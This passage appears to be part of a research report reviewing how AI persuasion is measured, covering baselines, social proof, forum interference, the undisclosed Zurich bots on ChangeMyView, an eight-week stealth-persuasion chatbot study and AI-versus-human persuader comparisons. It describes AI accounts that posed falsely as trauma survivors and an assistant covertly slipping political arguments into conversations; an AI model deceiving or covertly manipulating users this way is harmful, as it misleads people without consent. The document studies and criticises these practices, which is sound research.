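A persuader in a model-on-model test usually states its claim several times while giving reasons for it. If the persuadee would have been persuaded by the claim alone, the score overstates the effect of the reasons. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a success whenever the persuadee adopts a false answer, without subtracting the effect of a bare assertion. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' version of this test, the typical model succeeded with 63% of the paragraphs in which it actually argued for the false claim. That figure alone doesn't show how often the sentence "The answer is B" would have succeeded by itself.

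A model's baseline score, measured without persuasion tactics, can even exceed its score with them. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether changes in a model's stated position lasted through eight unrelated exchanges. For GPT and Mistral models, every tactic produced more lasting changes than the baseline. For Llama, the baseline produced the most. Without that comparison, Llama's scores under the tactics would have made it look highly persuadable.

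As in studies of people, a missing baseline doesn't change the order of two persuaders, but it can make the relative gap between them look much smaller. Suppose persuader A scores 0.40 and persuader B scores 0.35 with the same persuadee, and repeating the claim without reasons scores 0.30. A looks 14% more persuasive than B, although its reasons added twice as much to the score (0.10 against 0.05). A figure such as the 30% lead over Claude 3 Haiku is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

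For persuadees, even the ranking can change, because each one has its own baseline. One persuadee could move by 0.50 when it would have moved by 0.45 on the bare claim, while another moves by 0.40 when it would have moved by 0.10. The first has the higher score, but the arguments have six times as much effect on the second. In Hu and Qu's models, the rate without a speaker ranged from 42% to 92%, so such reversals are quite possible.

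An evaluator can avoid both problems by adding two conditions for every persuadee. In one, the persuadee rates the claim again. In the other, it reads the claim as many times as the persuader would state it, with no reasons and no speaker. The difference between the second condition and the full conversation shows what the persuader's reasons and presence add. Someone studying how easily an attacker could mislead an AI agent might prefer the total effect of the conversation, since the attacker would also benefit from merely stating the claim.

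Some researchers try to confirm that a change is genuine by asking again afterwards. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) repeats the original question without the persuasive context. This resembles letting a person answer in private, but a person can keep a new belief after the conversation ends, whereas a conversation doesn't alter a model's parameters. If the new prompt contains nothing from the conversation, the persuasion can't affect the answer. If it contains part of the conversation, the model may still be going along with the persuader.

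### Models compared with people

Dementaviciute and colleagues report that human data agree well with automated methods that score the quality of arguments, but only sometimes with automated methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour, which include tests on simulated persuadees.

Bozdag and colleagues' benchmark ranked Claude 3 Opus above Claude 3 Haiku, and Haiku above Claude 2, the same order Anthropic's study of human readers had found. This agreement is encouraging, but with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The order also follows the models' general ability. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran an adapted version of the benchmark on 15 models, its ranking correlated at 0.90 with their scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. A test could therefore rank persuaders much as people do simply because more capable models tend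 to be better at persuading both language models and people.

The same team compared this benchmark with eight other automated tests, most of which also used simulated persuadees. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.25, and among the five most advanced models it was zero. The tests therefore can't all predict well which model would persuade people most, though some disagreement was likely because the tasks differed and some models refused the manipulative ones.

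The medical task in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* is nearly the same as the one Zhong and colleagues gave to people. In the first of Zhong and colleagues' two studies, people gave extra weight to human clinicians, while the models weighted human and AI clinicians almost identically, at 0.664 and 0.660. Tests that use a model in place of a person might therefore miss an effect that the "AI" label has on people.

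Soffer and colleagues compare their models with people in a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues. Among people, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to their own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another group. The models' conformity changed in the same directions, but the gap between the two kinds of majority was 9 points instead of 50.

A single truthful ally sharply reduced conformity in Asch's subjects. But when Soffer and colleagues gave a model a truthful ally from the other group, its conformity to a wrong majority from its own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. An evaluator who used these models to predict how people would respond to a lone dissenter among several chatbots could therefore be wrong about whether the dissenter would raise or lower conformity.

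## Measuring persuasion outside the survey experiment

Paid participants and simulated persuadees read what the researcher gives them. On a social network, people choose which conversations to join and can see how others have reacted. A comment in favour of the tram line may have 40 up-votes and several approving replies, some of them from accounts run by the same operator. The comment's arguments may have prompted some of those reactions, but the reactions then influence later readers.

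### What a visible count can do

Popularity can change people's choices without any argument. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A random fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest, split at random among eight separate "worlds", also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started from zero.

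In all eight worlds, downloads were concentrated on fewer songs than among people who saw no download counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The download counts changed which songs people downloaded much more than how many. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, people in the first of two experiments downloaded an average of 1.2 songs with counts and 1.1 without. In the second, they downloaded 1.4 with counts and 1.5 without. A study that measured only total downloads would have missed most of the effect.

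Salganik and colleagues' second experiment also sorted the songs by popularity, and the effects were larger. They attribute this to a stronger social signal, but songs at the top of a list are also easier to find. The share of female participants also differed, at 36% in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Forums that sort comments by votes likewise put the most popular comments where they are easiest to find.

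False popularity counts can affect what becomes popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' popularity counts in a similar market with 12,207 participants, and most songs then moved towards their false ranking.

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a comparable test on a real news site. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial up-vote or down-vote. MIT News reports that, compared with untreated comments, those given an artificial up-vote were 32% more likely to get an up-vote from the next reader and had final ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes led to more down-votes, but also to enough corrective up-votes to cancel them out.

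The researchers chose the comments at random, so better writing can't explain the difference. The artificial votes could still have changed the results by attracting different voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team followed the same users over time to check this. The artificial votes did encourage more people to vote, but the share of up-votes also changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from a change in how people judged the comments.

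That is the effect of social proof on a comment's rating, and it needn't carry over to opinions on the comment's subject. Someone can up-vote a well-written case for the tram line and still oppose the line. MIT News also reports that up-votes led to more up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT.

### When participants influence one another

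In a forum thread, unlike in most survey experiments, one person's treatment can affect other people's responses. Researchers call this *interference*, and *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* describes it as a treatment "spilling over" from treated people to others.

Suppose an evaluator adds an AI commenter to a thread about a tram but hides its comments from a random half of the members. Average support would be 50 without the AI, and reading its comments adds 8 points to a member's support. The people it persuades then post favourable replies that everyone can see. These replies add 2 points to everyone's support when half the members read the AI's comments, and 4 points when all of them do.

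In the half-treated thread, support averages 60 among members who read the AI's comments and 52 among the others. The 8-point gap excludes the influence of the replies because they reached both groups. Showing the AI's comments to everyone would raise support by 12 points, to 62. If persuaded members also repeated the AI's arguments to people who hadn't read them, the gap would fall below 8 and understate the argument effect as well.

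Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose two comments would get 20 votes each, and artificially boosting one moves 5 votes to it from the other. The boosted comment then leads 25 to 15. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of 10 votes, but the boost added only 5, and boosting both comments would add none.

### Randomising whole groups

The usual remedy is to randomise whole threads, so that the AI takes part in some and not in others. To measure spillover too, researchers can randomise twice. They first choose which groups receive any treatment, and then choose who receives it within those groups. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains this approach for vaccines, which can protect unvaccinated neighbours. In the tram example, with half the members of each treated thread reading the AI's comments, it gives:

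| Effect | Comparison | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | AI's readers and other members of the same threads | 60 − 52 = 8 |
| Indirect (spillover) | Non-readers in threads with the AI and members of threads without it | 52 − 50 = 2 |
| Total | AI's readers and members of threads without it | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Overall | Everyone in threads with the AI and everyone in threads without it | 56 − 50 = 6 |

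*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* used this design for a health campaign in Honduras. The researchers randomly set the share of households in each village that would receive the campaign, and then randomly chose the households.

The calculation assumes that nothing spills over from one group to another. Spillover is more likely between forum threads than between distant villages, because forum members read many threads. Researchers can instead randomise clusters of people who mostly interact with one another. Simulations in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) showed that this can greatly reduce the bias from spillover, especially when social interactions are strong. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) notes that it can also increase the variance.

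Variance rises because members of one thread tend to resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information. With m people per thread, the required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The ICC, or *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between threads. With 25 people per thread and an ICC of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Detecting the 8-point argument effect took 154 people per group in a survey, so it would take about 340 per group here, or 14 threads with the AI and 14 without.

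Parallel worlds, like those in the music experiment, are a stricter version of group randomisation. An evaluator could open eight copies of the tram forum with the same starting posts and add the AI to four chosen at random. There are 70 ways to choose four worlds out of eight, so if the AI had no effect, its four worlds would rank highest in only one experiment in 70 on average. With only one world of each kind, the AI's world would rank higher by chance half the time.

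### Hiding or randomising the votes

Randomising which threads the AI comments in measures the combined effect of its comments and the reactions they attract. To separate the two, researchers could also hide the vote counts in a random half of the threads with the AI and a random half of those without it. The AI's effect in threads without counts is closer to the effect of its arguments alone, although readers can still see approving replies. The comments also need to appear in random order, because sorting them by votes would reveal which ones are popular even without the counts.

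Alternatively, researchers could display random vote counts, which would measure how much a given number of votes adds to the same comment's persuasiveness. Both methods require control over what users see, so they are easier on a purpose-built forum than on a commercial one. Invented counts also deceive users, who may pass the false impression to people outside the study.

### The reflection problem

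Social influence is hard to identify from existing data without an experiment. If people in enthusiastic threads are more enthusiastic themselves, the thread may have influenced them, enthusiasts may have gathered in the same threads, or everyone there may have read the same news story.

The economist Charles Manski calls this the *reflection problem*. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell from the movements whether the image caused the person to move, the person caused the image to move, or something else moved both.

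A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, makes the difficulty concrete:

person's support = own part + β × average support in the thread

The own part covers everything that affects a person's support, such as their commute or the arguments they have read, except the group's influence. The weight β measures how strongly people follow the group. If the average own part in a thread is c, the thread's average support is c / (1 − β).

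Suppose average support is 50 in thread A and 60 in thread B. Very different explanations fit these figures equally well:

| Weight on the group (β) | Average own part in A | Average own part in B | Rise in average support if an AI adds 2 points to everyone's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

The AI's effect on the thread is five times as large in the last row as in the first, and collecting more threads of the same kind would not show which row is right. Adding the AI to randomly chosen threads would measure the total rise it causes. But a rise of 4 points could mean that the AI added 4 points and members ignored one another, or that it added 2 and their influence on one another doubled that. Varying the share of members who see the AI's comments helps to distinguish these cases, because any effect on members who don't see the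 comments must come through the group.

### The undisclosed bots on ChangeMyView

The best-known attempt to measure AI persuasion on a real forum took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a *delta* to a comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there without disclosing that AI had written them.

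The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* counted a comment as persuasive if it earned a delta. AI comments tailored to a person's inferred characteristics, such as age, gender and politics, earned one 18% of the time, compared with 17% for generic AI comments, 9% for comments from a model trained on past delta-winning comments, and about 3% for ordinary users' comments. The researchers therefore reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as ordinary users.

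A delta is a meaningful outcome because people award it without a researcher asking them to. But it is also a public gesture on a forum whose members value open-mindedness. It can mark a small concession or a complete reversal, and it misses readers who changed their minds without saying so.

The comparison with ordinary users is the weakest part of the study because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. The 3% figure for ordinary users includes hasty comments and jokes, and the AI and human comments may have differed in timing, length and the kinds of posts they answered. The researchers did randomly assign posts to the three versions of the AI, so the comparison between tailored and generic comments is fair, and the one-point gap suggests that tailoring added little.

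Besides the arguments, people on the forum could see votes, other members' replies and each user's total number of deltas, which ChangeMyView displays next to their name. As the AI accounts collected deltas, readers of their later comments could see that they had already persuaded other people. Some accounts also claimed relevant personal experience, posing for example as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The study did not vary these cues separately, so we can't tell how many deltas the arguments alone would have earned.

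When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they objected that nobody had consented, that the bots' comments had included false accounts of sensitive experiences, and that the researchers had profiled people from their posting histories. The experiment also broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

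The researchers apologised for the disruption but defended the study, saying that they had read every comment before posting it so they could screen out harmful ones, that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

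Disclosure at the moment of persuasion would have changed what the study measured, but that doesn't justify getting no consent at all. Researchers can tell volunteers in advance that they may meet AI accounts or persuasive messages, without saying when. These volunteers may be more suspicious than ordinary users, but that seems a modest drawback compared with deceiving strangers about rape.

### Awards from bots

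Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested a much simpler kind of influence on Reddit. They selected 2,442 posts and comments on uncontroversial subjects and randomly assigned most of them to receive an award worth a dollar from either an apparent human or an obvious bot. A short message praised the author's logic, empathy or morals, or said that the post had won a lottery. A control group received nothing.

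The awards did not make people post more over the next 12 hours. Recipients of a lottery award from a bot posted less than the control group (p = 0.027). When a "human" praised people for their morals, their later posts got more votes (p = 0.048). The researchers had planned to correct for multiple tests but reported uncorrected values. They acknowledge that the increase in votes is no longer significant after a correction. The evidence for the drop in posting is also weak, given the number of comparisons.

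This is compatible with the finding that one up-vote can lead to more. Muchnik and colleagues measured how readers judged a comment after someone had approved of it, while Oda and colleagues mainly measured what the comment's author did next, and did not measure opinions. Other users could see the award's badge but not who had given it or why, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether approval from a bot influences onlookers less than approval from a person.

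This experiment also lacked participants' informed consent. The researchers obtained ethical approval and avoided sensitive subjects, and they argue that collecting more data would be hard to justify because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone.

### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

Other researchers have built their own small networks. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 play a 40-round game. In each round, random pairs described the same abstract shape and earned more when their descriptions were similar. The researchers varied the share of AI agents in the group and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

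| Share of AI agents | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 24 | 21 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Similarity of final descriptions | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The paper concludes that a few agents help people to agree, a moderate number disrupts agreement, and a large number restores it on the agents' terms. But judging by the participant numbers, there was only one group for each share of agents. The significance tests treat group members as independent, although they had spent 40 rounds copying one another. One influential early description could have made a group's score high or low regardless of the share of agents, so establishing the pattern requires several groups at each share.

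The six people in the mostly AI group reported less agreement with the final description than people in the group with the fewest AI agents. This fits compliance better than persuasion, as expected when a game pays people to match their partners.

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) had participants in a 25-position network choose and rewrite statements about whether red meat causes disease. After eight rounds, polarisation was 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in a network that was half AI, but the researchers ran each of these only once, a limitation they acknowledge. They ran the all-AI network 21 times, and the confidence interval implies that its final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If human networks vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be chance. The researchers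 also asked people which statement the group would agree with, not what they themselves believed.

A larger experiment by Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, had 1,265 participants. They rated how far they believed a political statement, saw three responses, and could change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, an AI with access to news articles replaced one of them and argued for the correct answer in a style tailored to the reader. Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the AI and 0.10 without it, on a five-point scale. (One of the paper's tables swaps the two labels.)

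Keeping the number of responses at three was sensible, but the AI changed the balance of opinion as well as the quality of the arguments. If each participant has an even chance of being right, a majority of three participants is right half the time, while a majority of two participants and an AI that is always right is correct 75% of the time. Another group could have seen the AI's rating without its reasons, to show how much the extra correct vote contributed.

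Participants also chose three of six accounts to follow, and 70% of those offered the AI followed it at least once. Proma and colleagues report that these participants also chose more accurate people to follow, but they calculated this after removing the most accurate account each participant followed, which was the AI if the participant had followed it. If a participant always follows the three most accurate accounts, the calculation averages the second and third best people when the AI isn't offered, but the best and second best people when it is. The people followed would therefore seem more accurate even if the AI had no influence on the choice.

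### Eight weeks of ordinary use

These experiments still showed people the AI's messages. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a study of persuasion about universal basic income, instead tested what happens when people mostly choose what to talk about. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against the person's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

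The stealth effect was 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.069), far below the open conversation's 0.36. Measured in votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the stealth effect was about 1 percentage point and the open conversation's was about 21.

One reason for the gap is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Assignment to the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to receive at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side. If each of these additional people had shifted their views as much as those in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18, about five times the actual result.

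The arguments were therefore also weaker when people did receive them, with an estimated effect of only 0.068 on those people. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many stealth arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the UK studies, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.13 in a month, which is still nearly twice 0.068. They had planned a follow-up four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so we don't know how long the open conversation's effect lasted.

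The researchers conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the political risk from chatbots. This is convincing in the case where a company secretly instructs its assistant to slip in a political argument. Users noticed even this restrained attempt to some extent. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Opportunities to slip in such arguments are also rare. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during a week in September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited in the study.

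The survey results remain useful for estimating what happens once a persuasive conversation starts. The 0.36 matters to a campaign that can get voters to talk to its chatbot, but the campaign also needs to know how many would agree to talk and how long the effect would last. Multiplying a survey effect by the size of the electorate assumes that everyone has the conversation.

The experiment did not test peer effects, because every conversation was private, with no votes, followers or other speakers. Its small result therefore doesn't show that a group of AI accounts on a public forum would have little influence. The experiment also couldn't show how users might influence one another. The researchers invited nearly five million voters to find their participants, so few participants probably had friends in the study. If a company changed its chatbot for everyone, friends who had each moved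 slightly might reinforce one another's views. With a weight of 0.5 on the group, as in the middle row of the reflection example, an effect of 0.034 would double to 0.068.

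## What current persuasion evaluations control for

AI companies, government institutes and academics evaluate persuasion in many ways, but they designed few of these evaluations with social proof in mind. The table below compares the main ones, three of which this report has not yet described. In OpenAI's *ChangeMyView test*, raters judge how persuasive a model's replies to forum posts are. In its *MakeMePay* test, one language model tries to persuade another to hand over money. The *Attempt to Persuade Eval*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, records whether a model will argue for a harmful position when told to.

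In the table, a rating is "private" if the researchers see it but the persuader never does. An evaluation controls for repetition if it can separate the effect of hearing a claim several times from the effect of the reasons or speakers.

| Evaluation | Target of the persuasion | Comparison | Visible speakers or votes | Majority claims in the messages | Controls for repetition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
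| Hackenburg and colleagues | People | Off-topic AI chat; human persuaders | No | Not varied | No | Private rating; donation |
| UK studies (2025) | People | Off-topic AI chat; short message | No | One of eight prompts called for them | No | Private rating |
| Chen and colleagues | People | Unrelated video or blank page; advocate's video | No | Not varied | No | Private rating |
| DeliberationBench | People | Off-topic AI chat | No | Not varied | No | Private rating |
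| Anthropic's 2024 study | People | Human writers; arguments against facts | No | Not varied | No | Private rating |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation study | People | Cards with arguments | No | Counted in part, as "social conformity pressure" | No | Private rating; petition |
| PUPPET study | People | AI without a hidden aim | No | Not counted separately | No | Private rating |
| Book study | People | Search engine; neutral chatbot | No | Counted | No | Choice of a book |
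| Song and colleagues | People | One chatbot | Yes | Only with several chatbots | Yes, same script | Private rating |
| ChangeMyView test | Nobody (raters judge texts) | Replies by people | No | Not varied | No | Rating of the text |
| MakeMePay | A language model | Other models | No | Not varied | No | Simulated payment |
| *Persuade Me if You Can* | A language model | Other models | No | Not varied | No | Stated rating |
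| BenchForm | A language model | The same model alone | Yes | Speakers are the signal | No | Answer to a question |
| Hu and Qu | A language model | Same assertion, no speaker | Yes | Speakers are the signal | Yes | Answer to a question |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Nobody | Other models | No | Not counted | Not relevant | Whether the model tries |

Eight of the nine evaluations that try to persuade people use one persuader at a time. This format keeps participants from seeing several speakers agree or a comment with 40 up-votes, which is an advantage over an experiment on a public forum. But an AI can still tell people what most others think, and only three of the eight teams varied or counted such claims.

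Researchers can mistake the influence of peers for the strength of an argument. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that people's ideas about the AI matter too. They draw on transcripts from Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy beliefs, in which some participants resisted the chatbot by treating it as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Someone who imagines that a chatbot has read everything may accept its claims for equally poor reasons.

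### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders so far, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were told to rely on information.

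The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders to compete with the AI. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The third group were canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

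| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's lead over human persuaders is more reliable than the effects in the middle column, because any error in the control group's average cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other. Even the best individual human persuader had a smaller estimated effect than AI, at 9.9 points compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments.

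Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, so no label could sway them. Many could probably guess, though, because the AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep to about 55 words. The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

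Because the models, the basic strategy and the issues stayed the same, the restriction must have caused the drop. Hackenburg and colleagues think it did so by reducing how much information the AI gave. The restricted AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from 37 without the restriction. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

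This is good but not conclusive evidence that volume matters. Groups that make more claims also differ in other ways, and a slow reply gives people time to think of objections. The restricted AI also seemed 7.5 points more human. In Tomaino's experiments, people who thought they were talking to a person argued back more and were harder to persuade, so part of the drop could have come from the AI seeming more human.

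However, matching speed and length doesn't control for the number of majority claims. A short message can still include "Most people in Britain support this." The restriction reduces how much the AI can say, so it probably makes fewer majority claims and gives fewer facts about the policy, but the researchers did not vary the two separately. Their count of fact-checkable claims treats a poll result the same as an estimate of the policy's cost.

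Suppose one claim in 20 is about what most people think, and that such claims occur independently. The chance that a conversation contains at least one is:

- unrestricted AI: 1 − 0.95³⁷ = 85%
- restricted AI: 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The restriction would then remove majority claims from 39% of conversations. If hearing such a claim adds 7 points, as the three chatbots' agreement did in the tram example, removing these claims would account for 0.39 × 7 = 2.7 of the 4.2 points. If it adds 2 points, removing them would account for 0.8. Either way, the restricted AI would still cite a majority in nearly half its conversations, so its remaining effect would not come from its arguments alone either.

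The true share of majority claims may be much lower, and outsiders can't easily check. The team published 24 example transcripts but withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the study, because transcripts often contain personal data and others could use them to train more persuasive models. These concerns are reasonable, but the institute could count the majority claims itself and publish the totals, as it did for other measures.

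It could also run the experiment with a random half of the AIs banned from making majority claims. The comparison between the restricted and unrestricted AIs had a standard error of about 0.7 points. An equally precise comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect of the ban.

False majorities are especially worrying because participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

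### Donations, and what remained months later

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with an off-topic chat, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence.

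Hackenburg and colleagues described this as nearly three times as much in the June 2026 version of the paper, and the figures in their later revision give a ratio of 3.2. Neither number deserves much weight, because the ratio depends heavily on the average donation in a control group of only 341 people. If that average happened to be 3 pence too high, the true effects would be 24.3 and 9.6 pence and the ratio would fall to 2.5, but the gap between AI and canvassers would stay at 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

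The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, but did not vary whether it mentioned other donors. Fundraisers have long known that showing people a list of generous neighbours raises donations, so it would be worth counting how often the AI and the canvassers mentioned other donors. The result does show that the AI's advantage extends to persuading people to give up small amounts of real money.

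In September 2026, the team contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their policy opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

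The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness towards the experimenters. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points, but it gives little reason to rule out politeness for the other 11.

### Chatbots against a campaign video

Chen and colleagues compared AI with the kind of message a political campaign might otherwise use. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On immigration, the models argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. Other participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, or an unrelated video as a placebo.

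Compared with the placebo, the chatbots raised the share of people who expressed support by 20.3 percentage points, and the human video raised it by 13.5. The difference between the chatbots and the video is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Comparing the chatbot with the video advert helps a campaign choose between them, but it doesn't show that the AI argued better than the human. The median chatbot conversation contained 614 words from the AI, while the video, at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, contained between 75 and 150. The AI in the other study was much less persuasive when it had to write less, so the difference in length alone might explain the gap. The placebo also didn't control for the experience of using a chatbot.

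The second topic shows how fragile a human baseline can be. A technical fault replaced the video against a higher minimum wage with a blank page, so the researchers used the effect of 0.097 from an earlier study of theirs. Reweighting that study to match the new participants reduced the effect to 0.059, compared with 0.136 for the chatbots. The chatbots' effect is larger than either human figure, but the gap is about twice as large after reweighting.

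A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models on 6,157 people, without a human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (0.187), followed by GPT-5 (0.156), Gemini 3 (0.147) and Grok 4 (0.118). Claude ranked first and Grok last on every topic, though the gaps between adjacent models are small compared with their margins of error.

Majority claims can change a ranking like this one, since one model may make them more often than another and gain more from them. Suppose model A's arguments are worth 8 points and it makes a majority claim in 60% of conversations, while model B's are worth 10 points and it does so in 10%. If the claim adds 7 points in each of those conversations, A averages 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 12.2 and B averages 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 10.7, so A ranks first despite its weaker arguments. Chen and colleagues didn't rate majority claims separately, so we can't tell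 whether they affected the ranking.

### Seven studies that are hard to combine

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of separate studies. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) looked for experiments that compared language models with human persuaders. Of the 49 papers they read in full, they rejected 38 for unsuitable methods, such as having no valid comparison between AI and human messages, and four for lacking the necessary data. The remaining seven studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 separate comparisons.

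On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, a difference indistinguishable from zero. This means the models did about as well as the humans, not that they failed to persuade anyone. The individual results varied a lot, and about 76% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce.

The designs help to explain why. Five of the 12 comparisons used live conversations and seven used a single written message. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the subjects included vaccination, propaganda and quiz questions. Even the word "persuasive" meant different things:

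| What the researchers measured | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether people followed the persuader's advice | Answers in a quiz |
| What people said they would do | Intentions about health |
| Opinions | Support for a policy |
| How effective people thought the message was | Ratings of pro-vaccination texts |

The last of these isn't a change of mind at all. A committed opponent of vaccination can recognise an effective leaflet.

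Hölbling and colleagues found that the type of model, the format and the subject together explained 82% of the differences between studies, although none was significant alone. With only 12 results, a formula with several categories can fit well by chance, so this is more a suggestion for future research than a finding.

They also recorded the length of the messages, whether the AI tailored them, and where participants came from. They did not record whether the messages mentioned what most people think or do. If the human writers in one study quoted polls and the AI didn't, the comparison would understate how good the AI's arguments were, and the pooled average would include that error.

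The search ended in May 2025, so the average describes models that are now well out of date. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the larger advantages in recent studies to newer models and live conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit that explanation but also suggest that reply length matters as much as the AI's skill.

### OpenAI's tests and its safety framework

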